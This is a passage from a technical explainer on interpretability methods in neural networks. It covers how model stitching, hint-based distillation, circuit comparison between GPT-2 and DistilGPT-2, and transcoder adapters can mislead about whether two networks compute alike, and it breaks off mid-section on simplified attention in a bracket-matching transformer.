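2. Put a stitch s between them. It is normally an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant to each result.
3. Train only the stitch.
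4. Measure the accuracy of the joined network on test inputs and compare it with the receiver's own.

In an image network, a layer's activations form a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each position. The stitch applies the same affine map at every position, so it can mix the numbers in a list but can't move information from one position to another.

There are two main ways to train the stitch. Task loss matching adjusts it until the joined network gives the right labels. Direct matching ignores the labels and makes the translated activations as close as possible to those that the receiver's own early layers produce for the same input:

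$$\text{task loss:}\;\; \min_s\, \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(B_{>l}(s(A_{\le l}(x))),\,y\big) \qquad\quad \text{direct:}\;\; \min_s\, \mathbb{E}\,\big\|s(A_{\le l}(x)) - B_{\le l}(x)\big\|$$

Here y is the correct label for the input x, 𝓛 is the classification error that training reduces, and 𝔼 is the average over inputs. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) tried both task loss matching and direct matching on pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Task loss matching nearly always preserved the receiver's accuracy and became the usual choice, while direct matching worked at many layers but failed badly at others.

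### From compatible layers to shared features

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. They found that some early layers of a network trained to recognise places worked when placed before the later layers of AlexNet, an object classifier. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used stitching to decide between two views of training. In the "snowflakes" view, every successful network learns its own internal features, which are useless to any other network. In the "Anna Karenina" view, all successful networks learn roughly the same features.

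Their results supported the second view. Stitching together networks with different random starting weights added at most 3% to the error rate, and stitching an ordinary classifier to a network that had learned its features from unlabelled images added at most 5%. Senders that were wider, or had trained on more data or for longer, improved weaker receivers. Bansal and colleagues concluded that such networks have nearly equivalent representations.

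They also gave good reasons to prefer stitching to CKA. If we add 1,000 units that output random noise to a layer, its CKA with the original layer falls, but a stitch can give the new units zero weight. Moving inputs in a direction that later layers ignore can also greatly lower CKA, but a stitch can give that direction zero weight too. A loss of three percentage points of accuracy from stitching is also easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.8.

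The stitch might learn the task by itself, so Bansal and colleagues kept it simple and also tried an untrained sender with random weights. Accuracy was much lower with the untrained sender, especially at deep layers, so the stitch could not do the task alone, at least on those images.

### Colour patches in place of digits

Smith and colleagues took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and coloured the backgrounds so that every 0 was on red, every 1 on green and so on. A network can classify these images by colour, shape or both. To get networks that relied on only one cue, they trained a shape network on digits with random background colours and a colour network on coloured backgrounds with random digits.

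The shape network alone was 97.8% accurate on the images with matching colours and digits. With the colour network's first layers stitched in front, the accuracy was 99.9%. Stitching in the opposite direction gave 100%. By the usual standard, the two networks are compatible in both directions, although one classifies by colour and the other by shape.

This result could arise because the colour network's early layers still carry the outline of the digit, even if its later layers ignore it, and the stitch passes that outline to a receiver that needs it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits. The receiver was now a greyscale digit classifier that was 99.0% accurate on its own task. They trained the sender on plain patches in ten colours, then trained and tested the stitch on such patches, giving each colour one of the ten labels. The joined network was 100% accurate at every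 layer they tried.

Next they removed the sender. They picked ten random points in a layer's activation space, generated a tight cluster of random variations around each, and gave each cluster a label. The stitch could connect these clusters to the shape network with no loss of accuracy. The table shows results for this and other pairings.

| Sender | Receiver trained on | Task for the joined network | Joined accuracy | Receiver on its own task |
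|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-patch network | greyscale digits | ten colours | 100% | 99.0% |
| Untrained network | greyscale digits | ten colours | 100% | 99.0% |
| None (noise clouds) | photographs, 1,000 categories | 1,000 clouds | 100% | 76.1% |
| Photograph classifier | recordings of birdsong | photographs, ten categories | 88.4% | 78.0% |

The results in the last two rows hold only for late layers. Stitching noise into the photograph classifier at either of the first two of six places gave an accuracy below 5%. With the birdsong classifier, stitching reached the original accuracy only immediately before the final layer.

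In another test, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. This also worked at the later layers. The receiver's last layers labelled activations that came from its own representation of a 7 as "8".

The experiments with patches and noise differ from how Bansal and colleagues used stitching, because the joined network performs a task the receiver wasn't trained for. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and say it was necessary to rule out leaking information. The experiment in the standard setting can't rule out a leak, but together the experiments still make a strong case, because the ones with patches and noise show that the stitch doesn't need shape information to get the right answers from a receiver that classifies by shape.

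The control with an untrained sender would have given some warning, because it also reached 100% on the colour patches. The trained sender's success there is therefore not evidence about its training. But Bansal and colleagues ran this control for only one of the designs they studied, and it isn't a standard requirement. Its outcome can also vary by chance. In a smaller digit network, untrained senders failed in the first runs but sometimes succeeded when Smith and colleagues repeated the runs with new random numbers.

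They also found contradictions in the idea that a successful sender has "better" features. On the images with matching colours and digits, putting the colour-patch network in front of the shape network raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, while putting the shape network in front of the colour-patch network raised accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%, so each network's features should be better than the other's. Even stitching the shape network to itself raised its accuracy to 99.5%, so the stitch was evidently doing more than translating.

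### Why well-separated clusters are enough

The receiver's last layers assign a label to every point in the space of activations, including points that no digit would produce. The stitch can therefore score well just by sending each class to a region that already has the right label.

Suppose the sender has two units, and its activations lie near (0, 0) for red patches, (1, 0) for green and (0, 1) for blue. The receiver labels points near (5, 5) as "0", points near (5, −5) as "1" and points near (−5, 0) as "2". This stitch makes red a 0, green a 1 and blue a 2:

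$$s(a_1,a_2) = (5,5) + a_1\,(0,-10) + a_2\,(-10,-5).$$

A green patch that lands slightly off centre, at (0.9, 0.1), goes to (4, −4.5), which is still close to the region for "1". Another affine map could send green to 0 and red to 1 equally well, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the three clusters represent.

This also works for ten classes. Some affine map sends ten cluster centres to any ten chosen targets, provided the centres don't all lie in a space of fewer than nine dimensions. Activations just before the final layer of a typical image network have hundreds of dimensions, so this condition is easy to meet. The clusters must be compact, because the map also stretches the scatter around each centre. When Smith and colleagues widened the noise clouds, the accuracy of a stitched digit classifier fell from 99.7% to 96.0%, compared with 98% for the original classifier on real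 digits. By choosing the width, they could make the accuracy on random noise higher than, lower than or exactly equal to the original's.

This also explains why untrained senders can pass. Random weights change how colours are represented but keep them distinct, so a single-layer probe could read the colour of a patch from any layer of an untrained network with perfect accuracy.

At earlier layers, a plain patch produces nearly the same activations at every position, apart from edge effects. A stitch that applies the same map at every position cannot turn these into the outline of a 7, so the receiver must be giving the label "7" to activations very unlike those of any handwritten 7.

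### Activations that the receiver never produces itself

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found the same problem in ordinary use, with real photographs and a task that both networks had learned. They started from the very modest requirement that each layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network. They tested ten copies each of ResNet-18, a common image network, and a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. They trained all of them on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

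They stitched every layer of the network to each layer of the same network in turn and noted which gave the highest accuracy. They repeated the test between separately trained copies of the network, where the best match should be the layer at the same depth. The table shows how often each method picked the expected layer.

| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, transformer |
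|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, judged by remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Weighted CCA | 100% | 100% | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| Guessing | 12.50% | 8.33% | 12.50% | 8.33% |

With task loss matching, a transformer layer was usually "less similar" to itself than to some other layer. The stitches started as direct matches. For a layer matched to itself, the direct match is the identity map, so training on the task must have moved the stitch away from a perfect solution.

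The percentages slightly overstate the failure, because many of the stitched networks had almost the same accuracy and a tiny gain from training could decide which layer came first. But a measure that gives nearly equal scores to a layer's immediate neighbour and to a layer at the other end of the network does little to distinguish between layers. *Model Stitching* (2022), a workshop paper by Adriano Hernandez and colleagues, had already found that late layers of small image networks could be stitched into much earlier ones with high accuracy.

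Balogh and Jelasity suspected that training the stitch on the task pushes it to produce activations outside the receiver's normal range. To check, they trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the layer's normal activations from those that unrelated images produce, then ran it on the stitch's output. A score of 0.5 means that the detector couldn't distinguish stitched from normal activations, and 1 means that it separated them perfectly. For task loss matching, most scores were high and many were close to 1, even where the joined network was very accurate. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network.

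A small calculation shows why training might have this effect. Suppose a receiver labels a picture "cat" or "dog" according to which of its last two units is larger, and both units normally stay between 0 and 1. For a picture of a cat, the usual training loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.31, when the activations are (1, 0), and almost zero when they are (50, 0). Both give the right answer, but training pushes the stitch towards the second, which the receiver would never produce by itself.

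Balogh and Jelasity still consider task loss matching suitable for showing that two layers are not compatible, since it will find almost any stitch that scores well. Smith and colleagues are more cautious, because a failure may only mean that training didn't find a good stitch. When they connected noise to an early layer of one network from several random starting points, accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%, so a failure is worth reporting only after several attempts.

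### Matching activations instead of labels

Direct matching avoids the main fault because it fits the stitch only to reproduce the receiver's normal activations. In Balogh and Jelasity's tests, the detector found nothing unusual wherever direct matching gave high accuracy, and accuracy was low where the match was poor. They also repeated Ding and colleagues' test with deleted principal components. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the fall in a probe's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.92 with direct matching, measured by the joined network's accuracy, and 0.72 with CKA.

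Its weakness is that, like any reconstruction error, it ignores which directions later layers use. This probably explains some of the failures that Csiszárik and colleagues saw. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, identify another cause of the low accuracy in Balogh and Jelasity's version, which fitted each stitch on only 100 images. Using the whole training set improved the accuracy.

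Functional latent alignment, their alternative, also compares what happens after the stitch. Let h_m(x) be the joined network's activations at layer m and g_m(x) the receiver's own. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sum_{m=l}^{k} C_m\,\frac{\|h_m(x)-g_m(x)\|}{\|g_m(x)\|},$$

where k is the last hidden layer and the weights C_m add up to 1. With all the weight on the first term, this is direct matching. The later terms penalise an error more if the receiver's own layers amplify it, and less if they ignore it. Each term is a hint loss, a penalty that researchers first used to train small networks to imitate large ones. The sum leaves out the final output, so that the stitch can't improve its score merely by pushing activations across a boundary between labels.

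Athanasiadis and colleagues tested the methods on properties that neither network had. In one experiment, they took two classifiers whose accuracy fell to 0% when an attacker made tiny, deliberate changes to the images. After training on altered images, task-trained stitches gave the joined network some resistance to such changes but lowered its accuracy on normal images. In another experiment, they added a small marker for each category to the images used to train the stitch. Neither network had been trained on images with these markers, but the task-trained stitches came to depend on them, and accuracy on unmarked images dropped.

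Direct matching and functional latent alignment were much steadier in both experiments, and functional latent alignment usually gave the more accurate joined networks. But with both methods, stitches at deep layers still used markers in fixed positions when the two networks had learned different tasks.

Athanasiadis and colleagues also partly defend the odd results between distant layers. With functional latent alignment, which never uses the labels, late layers could also replace the input to earlier ones, but not the reverse. They conclude that this asymmetry is a real property of the networks. Averaging the scores for both directions was enough to identify each layer as most similar to itself.

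### Changes that one network ignores and the other does not

All these methods check whether the receiver can use the sender's activations for a given set of images, but not whether the two networks ignore the same things. A colour network, for example, ignores a digit's shape, while a shape network ignores the background. In a revised version of their paper, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026), Athanasiadis and colleagues add this requirement.

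For each training image x, they start with random pixels and adjust them over 200 steps until the sender's activations at the cut are almost the same as for x. The resulting image x′ may look nothing like x, but the sender's later layers would respond to both in almost the same way. They train the stitch on these images, using the receiver's own response to x′ as the target, and then test the joined network on ordinary images.

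Suppose x is a 0 on a red background, and the sender classifies by colour while the receiver classifies by shape. Then x′ could be a red patch covered in scribble. The receiver's response to the scribble is unrelated to 0, so a stitch that learns to reproduce it will give bad answers for ordinary red 0s. If both networks classify by shape, x′ must keep whatever makes x a 0, and the receiver's response to it will be useful.

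With ordinary stitching, pairs of networks that relied on different cues appeared largely compatible. Direct matching detected a difference at many layers, but the networks appeared compatible again at the deepest layers, where the classes form tight clusters. With the new test, agreement between the joined network and the receiver dropped more sharply for these pairs. The test also largely prevented stitches from using markers absent from both networks' training data.

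The new test also changed a conclusion about networks trained to resist deliberate changes to images. Under ordinary stitching, they had looked much like networks without that training. They looked less alike under the new test, and pairs of resistant networks agreed with each other most closely.

The test works only if the stitch has to match the receiver's response. Training on the new images with the original labels gave much the same misleading results as before. A version that matched only the receiver's output probabilities also failed to find the obvious stitch between one large vision transformer and itself. Matching hidden activations was more reliable, but all the experiments used image classifiers, and there is no independent measure of how similar two trained networks are. The method also takes a lot of computation because it constructs a new image for every training image at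 every layer.

### Shared information about the label

A successful stitch does establish something, and Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make it precise. When the stitch is trained on the task, the gap between the joined network's lowest loss and the receiver's own loss measures

$$\text{missing information} = \max\Big(0,\; \min_s \text{loss}(B_{>l}\circ s\circ A_{\le l}) - \text{loss}(B)\Big).$$

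This is the label information that the receiver's activations provide and the sender's lack, as far as the permitted stitches and the receiver's last layers can extract it. It is correctly zero for the colour patches, because the label there is the colour, which the sender's activations contain. A fixed stitch can't restore facts about an individual input that the sender's activations have lost, so if the stitch succeeds, those activations must distinguish the classes.

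*KLAS* (2026) stitches networks together to trade accuracy against speed. It infers from a successful stitch only that the sender's representation contains enough "task-relevant information", even if its geometry is different. That is enough for building a faster classifier, but not for Bansal and colleagues' inference from compatibility to similar features, because colour and shape can carry the same information about a label without being the same feature.

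Almudévar and Ortega recommend stitching in both directions, since a single stitch shows only that the sender has everything the receiver has. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks and found that stitching often worked in only one direction. Two-way stitching is a sensible minimum, but it wouldn't have revealed the difference between the colour and shape networks, because stitching them worked in both directions.

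More detailed labels make the test stricter. Two layers that carry the same information about 100 categories of object also carry the same information about any 20 groups of those categories, but the reverse may be false. The strictest task is to reconstruct the whole input, since two layers that pass that test share everything they encode. If the task is only to classify ten digits, two layers can pass while sharing perhaps no more than the information needed to tell the digits apart. In the same set of comparisons, a stitched network often kept more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy even though the sender's activations matched the receiver's poorly.

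A working stitch between two networks therefore doesn't justify applying an explanation of the sender's layer, for instance that it detects background colour, to the receiver. Comparing the networks directly on images whose cues conflict is more informative. Given a 7 on the red background that normally goes with 0, the shape network should output 7 and the colour network 0.

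## Student networks trained to match a teacher's hidden layers

In distillation, researchers train one network, the student, to imitate another, usually larger network, the teacher. Some methods train the student to match the teacher's hidden layers as well as its answers, but this may not make the student reach its answers in the same way. When Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, made students match a teacher's layers in reverse order, the students often improved nearly as much as with the normal order.

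### Soft answers and hints

Geoffrey Hinton's group proposed a version of distillation in which the student learns from the teacher's output probabilities as well as from the correct labels. Suppose that for a picture of a cat, the teacher's last layer gives scores of 6 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "lorry". The usual conversion turns these into probabilities of 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002, from which the student can learn little more than it can from the label. If we first divide the scores by a "temperature" of 3, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the student can learn that this cat looks more like a dog than a lorry.

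Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, added hints from inside the teacher. They chose a middle layer of the teacher and a middle layer of the student, and trained the student to reduce

$$\text{hint loss} = \tfrac12\,\big\|\,u(x) - r(v(x))\,\big\|^2 .$$

Here u(x) is the teacher's activations for the input x, v(x) is the student's, and r is a map trained along with the student. The map is needed because the student's layer is usually narrower than the teacher's. The objective is the same as in direct matching of a stitch, except that the layers of the sender, here the student, are trained too.

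With a small computing budget, Romero and colleagues could train networks of up to five layers on labels alone, seven with distillation from outputs and thirteen with hints. On handwritten digits, a student with about 8% of the teacher's weights had an error rate of 1.9% when it learned from labels alone, 0.65% with distillation from outputs and 0.51% with hints. The teacher's error rate was 0.55%.

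### What the learned map can hide

Suppose a teacher receives two numbers, a and b, and answers whether their sum is more than 10. One unit of its hidden layer holds a + b and another holds a − b. The student's hidden layer just copies a and b. For a = 3 and b = 5, the teacher's activations are 8 and −2, and the student's are 3 and 5. A map from the student's layer to the teacher's can add a and b to get the first activation and subtract b from a to get the second. This map is right for every input, so the hint loss is zero. But the map does the adding, and researchers discard it after training, as *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) points out.

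The student could also have a third unit, which records the colour of the ink. The map can give this unit zero weight, so the hint loss stays at zero. If large totals in the training data are always in red ink, the student's later layers can use the colour alone instead of a and b.

The map in *FitNets* is even more flexible because it ends with the same nonlinear function as the teacher's layer, so it can compute a whole layer by itself. If the student has only computed the layer before the one it is supposed to match, the map can compute the missing layer.

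If the hint loss is zero, the student's layer contains the information in the teacher's layer in a form that is easy to extract. Neither of the two earlier XOR networks could reach zero hint loss with the other as its teacher, because each gives identical activations to two inputs that the other represents differently, and no map from those activations can separate the two inputs again. But a low hint loss, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the rest of the student uses the information.

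Even this guarantee may not hold by the end of training, because Romero and colleagues used the hint loss only in a first stage, to find good starting weights for the student's early layers. They then trained the whole student on labels and the teacher's outputs, and nothing in this second stage kept the matched layer close to the teacher's. They attributed the benefit of hints to easier training and regularisation (less overfitting to the training examples), and didn't claim that the student had learned the teacher's process.

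A student trained with hints often does better than one trained without them. The hints come from the teacher's intermediate steps, so the student may do better because it has learned those steps. If so, researchers could explain the small student and apply the explanation to the large teacher.

### Matching the layers in the wrong order

If the gain comes from following the teacher's steps, matching them in the wrong order should eliminate it. Yu and colleagues tested this on language tasks with 12-layer teachers and three-layer students. For translation and for turning data into text, the teachers had 12 layers in the encoder, which reads the input, and 12 in the decoder, which writes the output. The students had three in each. The students were as wide as their teachers, so their layers could be matched without a learned map.

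All students learned from the teacher's outputs. Some also had a penalty for the distance between their hidden layers and the teacher's, with the layers paired in one of four ways:

- forward: early student layers match early teacher layers, and late ones match late ones;
- reverse: the first student layer matches the latest of the chosen teacher layers, and so on backwards;
- all-to-one: every student layer matches the teacher's middle layer;
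- random: the same teacher layers as in forward matching, in a shuffled order that stays fixed during training.

BERT was the teacher for four classification tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). BART was the teacher for writing text from data (DART), and T5 was the teacher for translating English into Romanian. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the classification tasks and BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, for the other two.

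| Matching | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 | DART | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.5 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 48.8 | 25.9 |
| **Random starting weights** | | | | | | |
| None | 63.2 | 81.5 | 61.2 | 81.1 | 38.8 | 8.0 |
| Forward | 72.5 | 83.9 | 64.7 | 85.1 | 32.6 | 18.1 |
| Reverse | 69.3 | 84.3 | 65.2 | 83.3 | 33.1 | 17.2 |
| All-to-one | 74.0 | 83.4 | 65.0 | 85.4 | 33.9 | 17.2 |
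| Random | 71.2 | 82.4 | 64.4 | 82.9 | 32.7 | 16.7 |
| **Weights copied from the teacher** | | | | | | |
| None | 77.4 | 87.6 | 81.2 | 88.7 | 46.3 | 22.4 |
| Forward | 79.7 | 88.2 | 83.8 | 92.3 | 47.9 | 22.7 |
| Reverse | 79.2 | 88.1 | 83.2 | 89.6 | 48.5 | 21.6 |
| All-to-one | 79.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 91.4 | 47.1 | 21.9 |
| Random | 79.3 | 87.5 | 82.6 | 90.7 | 48.2 | 22.0 |

With random starting weights, reverse matching raised the translation score from 8.0 to 17.2, and forward matching raised it to 18.1. In reverse matching, the student's first layer imitates a late teacher layer and its last layer imitates an early one, so the student can't be following the teacher's steps in order. Since reverse matching helps by a similar amount, the improvement from forward matching isn't evidence that the student follows those steps. Researchers would have to examine the student's internal computations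 to find out whether it does.

The paper's title adds that the choice of layers "doesn't matter (much)", which is slightly too strong. Across the four classification tasks, reverse matching achieved about four-fifths of forward matching's total gain when the student started with random weights, but less than three-fifths when it started with copied weights. Yu and colleagues also trained deeper students with copied weights. On MNLI, a six-layer student scored 83.5 with forward matching but only 82.1 with reverse matching, the same as with no matching. With nine layers, none of the methods helped by more than 0.2 points. Yu and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise.

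Yu and colleagues explain this geometrically. A penalty on squared distance pulls the student's activations straight towards the teacher's. Suppose the student's activations are at (0, 0) and two teacher layers are at (10, 2) and (10, −3). Both pulls are mostly to the right, so a small step towards either layer also brings the student closer to the other. This happens whenever the angle between the two pulls is less than 90 degrees, as it mostly was when Yu and colleagues measured it on MNLI and translation. One likely reason is that each layer of these models adds to the previous layer's activations instead of replacing them, so neighbouring layers have similar activations.

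This explanation fits a student that is still far from its teacher. If the student in the example reaches (10, 0), the two pulls point in opposite directions, so it matters which layer it is matching. That might be why the order mattered more for the six-layer student on MNLI, although nobody has tested this. The explanation also doesn't show why the common direction should help. On DART with random starting weights, all four kinds of matching lowered the score by five or six points, and Yu and colleagues suspect overfitting.

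A better score doesn't show that a student has learned the teacher's answers. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) replaced the teacher with a dummy that gives every category the same probability. In one test with small photographs, networks trained without a teacher reached 64.0% accuracy, the best distilled students 64.4%, and the best students of the dummy 65.7%. The dummy's students disagreed with the real teacher on 24% of the images, more than the networks trained without a teacher did. The most strongly distilled students disagreed with the teacher on only 13.6%, but they copied its mistakes much more than its correct answers, probably in part because independently trained networks already agree on most of the easy images.

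### Looking for the teacher's mechanisms in the student

Researchers have already worked out several circuits in GPT-2, a 12-layer language model, which makes it convenient to compare internally with its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2. The student started with every other layer of the teacher and was then trained to match the teacher's outputs, but not its hidden layers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared layers at the same relative depth and found an average CKA of 0.92.

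They then gave both models two tasks. In the first, a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" should continue with "Anna". GPT-2 preferred the right name 94.8% of the time and the student only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. In the second, a sentence says that something lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17–, and the next two digits should be greater than 32. GPT-2 was right 94.0% of the time and the student 87.3%.

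The student seems to have kept much of the teacher's method for the second task. GPT-2 attends to the starting year with an attention head, a component that moves information between words. A head in the student's fifth layer attends to the words in almost the same pattern as one in the teacher's tenth layer, with an average correlation of 0.95. For the names task, some of the student's heads resemble the teacher's, with correlations of up to 0.78, but none picks out the right name.

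CKA was therefore high even though one mechanism worked and the other was missing. This may be partly because the scores were computed on children's stories rather than on the task sentences. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if it fits into the student's fewer layers, but two circuits in one pair of models aren't enough evidence to establish that. They also haven't traced the whole surviving circuit from the starting year to the answer.

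*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) studied the same two models on the task of continuing a series of numbers. The student had merged the work of two of the teacher's later layers into one, lost some components, and come to rely more on those it kept. Disabling the head that attends to the last number reduced the student's preference for the right answer by 78%, but the teacher's by only 35%. Someone who used the student to predict how the teacher responds to damage would therefore be badly wrong, even though both models can do the task.

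Haskins and Adams also propose a score for how well two models' internal components match. It pairs similar components and compares their importance, measured relative to the most important component in each model. For GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on the names task, the score is 0.92, although the student fails the task. Because the score uses relative importance, it can be high even if none of the student's components contributes much.

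*Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) provides better evidence for the other side. It matched only the attention heads that matter for a task, such as remembering which object is in which box. The teacher was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, and the students had 1 billion and 3 billion. The researchers disabled heads one at a time and paired each student head with the teacher head whose removal had the most similar effect on accuracy. They then trained the student's heads on the task, with an added penalty for low CKA between paired heads.

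The larger student's accuracy was 72% before training. Training the same heads on the task alone raised it to 77%. Accuracy reached 79% when whole layers also had to match the teacher's, and 82% when paired heads had to match instead. With randomly paired heads, it fell to 63%. On a second task, about what characters in a story believe, random pairing also left the student worse than before training. So unlike in Yu and colleagues' experiments, the wrong pairing made the student worse, and general regularisation can't explain the gain.

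Wadhwa and colleagues also checked the mechanism in the smaller student. Three heads that should attend to the object in the right box gave it 37% of their attention before training, 44% after training on the task alone and 56% with matching. They intervened on individual heads to measure how much each affects the answer. The rank correlation between the effects of paired heads rose from 0.18 to 0.55 with matching, but only to 0.27 without it. This is evidence that part of the mechanism transferred, though two heads can have equally large effects while doing different things. The method works only if researchers already know the teacher's circuit.

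Other studies find that students learn more from a teacher than its answers. According to *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), a student becomes less sensitive to colour if its teacher ignores colour. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that distilled students share more of the teacher's most influential combinations of inputs than other students do. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) finds that students use features much as their teachers do. But distillation methods differ greatly in how well they cope with misleading cues in the training images, according to *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026). Haskins and Adams cite 2024 work in which ordinary distillation often led students to rely on such cues. In that work, Jacobian matching, which also compares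 how outputs respond to small changes in the input, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Replacing only some of the layers

A student has its own later layers, so a researcher usually can't test its hidden activations in the teacher without a stitch. A replacement model keeps the original's layout, which allows a stricter test. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) used this test in a study of what further training had changed in a language model. The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the target was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version trained on a larger model's output to reason at length before answering.

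Each of the 28 layers has an attention part and an MLP, which processes the activations at each word separately. Hu and colleagues replaced the target model's MLPs with the base model's and added a transcoder adapter beside each one. Each adapter has 8,192 units, or features, of which on average ten or fewer are active at a time. It learns to supply the difference between the base MLP's output and the target MLP's.

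Training penalised the KL divergence between the final outputs, the squared distance between hidden states and the use of many features at once. A further penalty, the bridging loss, mixes the two models. Let h be the target's hidden state after layer ℓ and ĥ the replacement's, let M and M̂ be their layers, and let y be the target's output probabilities. The bridging loss adds up, over the layers,

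$$\text{KL}\big(y,\;M_{L}\cdots M_{\ell+1}(\hat h_\ell)\big)\;+\;\text{KL}\big(y,\;\hat M_{L}\cdots \hat M_{\ell+1}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The first term uses the replacement's early layers followed by the target's later layers, and the second does the opposite. Unlike standard model stitching, this method has no learned map between the two networks that could compensate for a mismatch. To save computation, each training step uses a single, randomly chosen ℓ.

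Suppose the target's hidden state is (100, 1) when the answer is "yes" and (100, −1) when it is "no", and its last layer uses only the second number. For (100, 1), it gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. The replacement's early layers get the sign of the second number wrong, but its last layer reverses the sign again, so its final output matches the target's exactly. The hidden states are also very close, since the squared distance between them is 4, or 0.04% of their squared length of 10,001. But if we feed the replacement's hidden state into the target's last layer, the probability of "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.05, and the KL divergence is about 2.7.

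The problem in this example doesn't show up in the output, because the later layers correct the earlier ones, or in the distance, because the large first number dominates it. Replacing only some of the layers separates the two errors, so one no longer corrects the other. It also shows how much an error affects the layers after it, whatever its size.

Hu and colleagues tested their adapters by replacing the first k layers, the last k layers or a single layer. The KL divergence was always lower than with all layers replaced, and it fell steadily as they kept more of the target's own layers. They conclude that each adapter layer imitates its own target layer and doesn't depend on later ones to correct it. When they trained an adapter without the bridging loss, the error in the hidden states stayed very low, but the KL divergence under partial replacement rose substantially, most of all when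 they replaced the last layers, so measuring only the hidden-state error would not have detected the problem.

The adapters do well partly because the bridging loss directly trains them to replace the first or last k layers. Replacing a single layer in the middle is a more independent test. The tests also cover fewer than a hundred of the 2²⁸ (about 268 million) ways to mix the two models' layers. They treat each layer as one step, so they can't show whether the adapter's features produce the layer's output in the same way as the original MLP.

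The densest adapter's most probable next word differed from the target's 9.2% of the time, compared with 28.5% without adapters. Hu and colleagues then used the adapters to explain why the target so often writes "wait" and starts again. They identified 5,623 features, about 2.4% of the total, that either promote words of hesitation or respond to fixed markers in the prompt. Removing these features from the replacement model cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand words or word fragments and more than halved answer length. Removing 50,000 random features had less effect.

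They also tested the explanation on the original reasoning model by subtracting the output of these features from its hidden states. Subtracting the output at half strength also shortened this model's answers, with a slight loss of accuracy. Subtracting it at full strength made the text incoherent, possibly because the features' inputs in the original model differed from those they had been trained on.

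## Simplified attention in a transformer that matches brackets

Researchers can also simplify a network without training another model to imitate it. To find out what an attention head does, they often keep only the few directions in which its activations vary most and look for a pattern there. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) put these reduced activations back into the network and checked whether its answers changed. They tested a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. With only 4 of 32 directions kept, the simplified version agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns of brackets. It agreed considerably less often on new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly.

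### Finding the bracket to close

The transformer learned to continue strings of nested brackets of 20 types. A closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. Here is a short string with three types:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `[` | `(` | `(` | `)` | `{` | `[` | `]` |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

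The depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. At the end of this string, the brackets at positions 1, 2 and 5 are still open, so the next closing bracket must be `}`. A simple way to work this out is to look back for the most recent opening bracket with the same depth as the current one, 3, which is the `{` at position 5. The `(` at position 3 also has depth 3, but it comes earlier and is already closed.

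The network has two layers with one attention head each, and it seems to work roughly as follows. The first head attends to the whole string, which lets the network work out the nesting depth at each position. The second head attends mainly to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth.

Friedman and colleagues trained the network on 200,000 strings with depths of up to 10. They then tested it on closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their opening brackets, using three kinds of string:

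- seen structures, where the order of opening and closing brackets matches a training string but the types differ, as in `([])` and `{()}`;
- unseen structures, where this order is new but the depth is still at most 10;
- greater depths, with nesting of up to 20.

The network was perfect on seen structures, nearly perfect on unseen ones and right about 75% of the time on greater depths.

### Three ways to simplify the second head

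In the second head, each position i has a query $q_i$, and each position j up to i has a key $k_j$. Both are lists of 32 numbers. The share of its attention that position i gives to position j is

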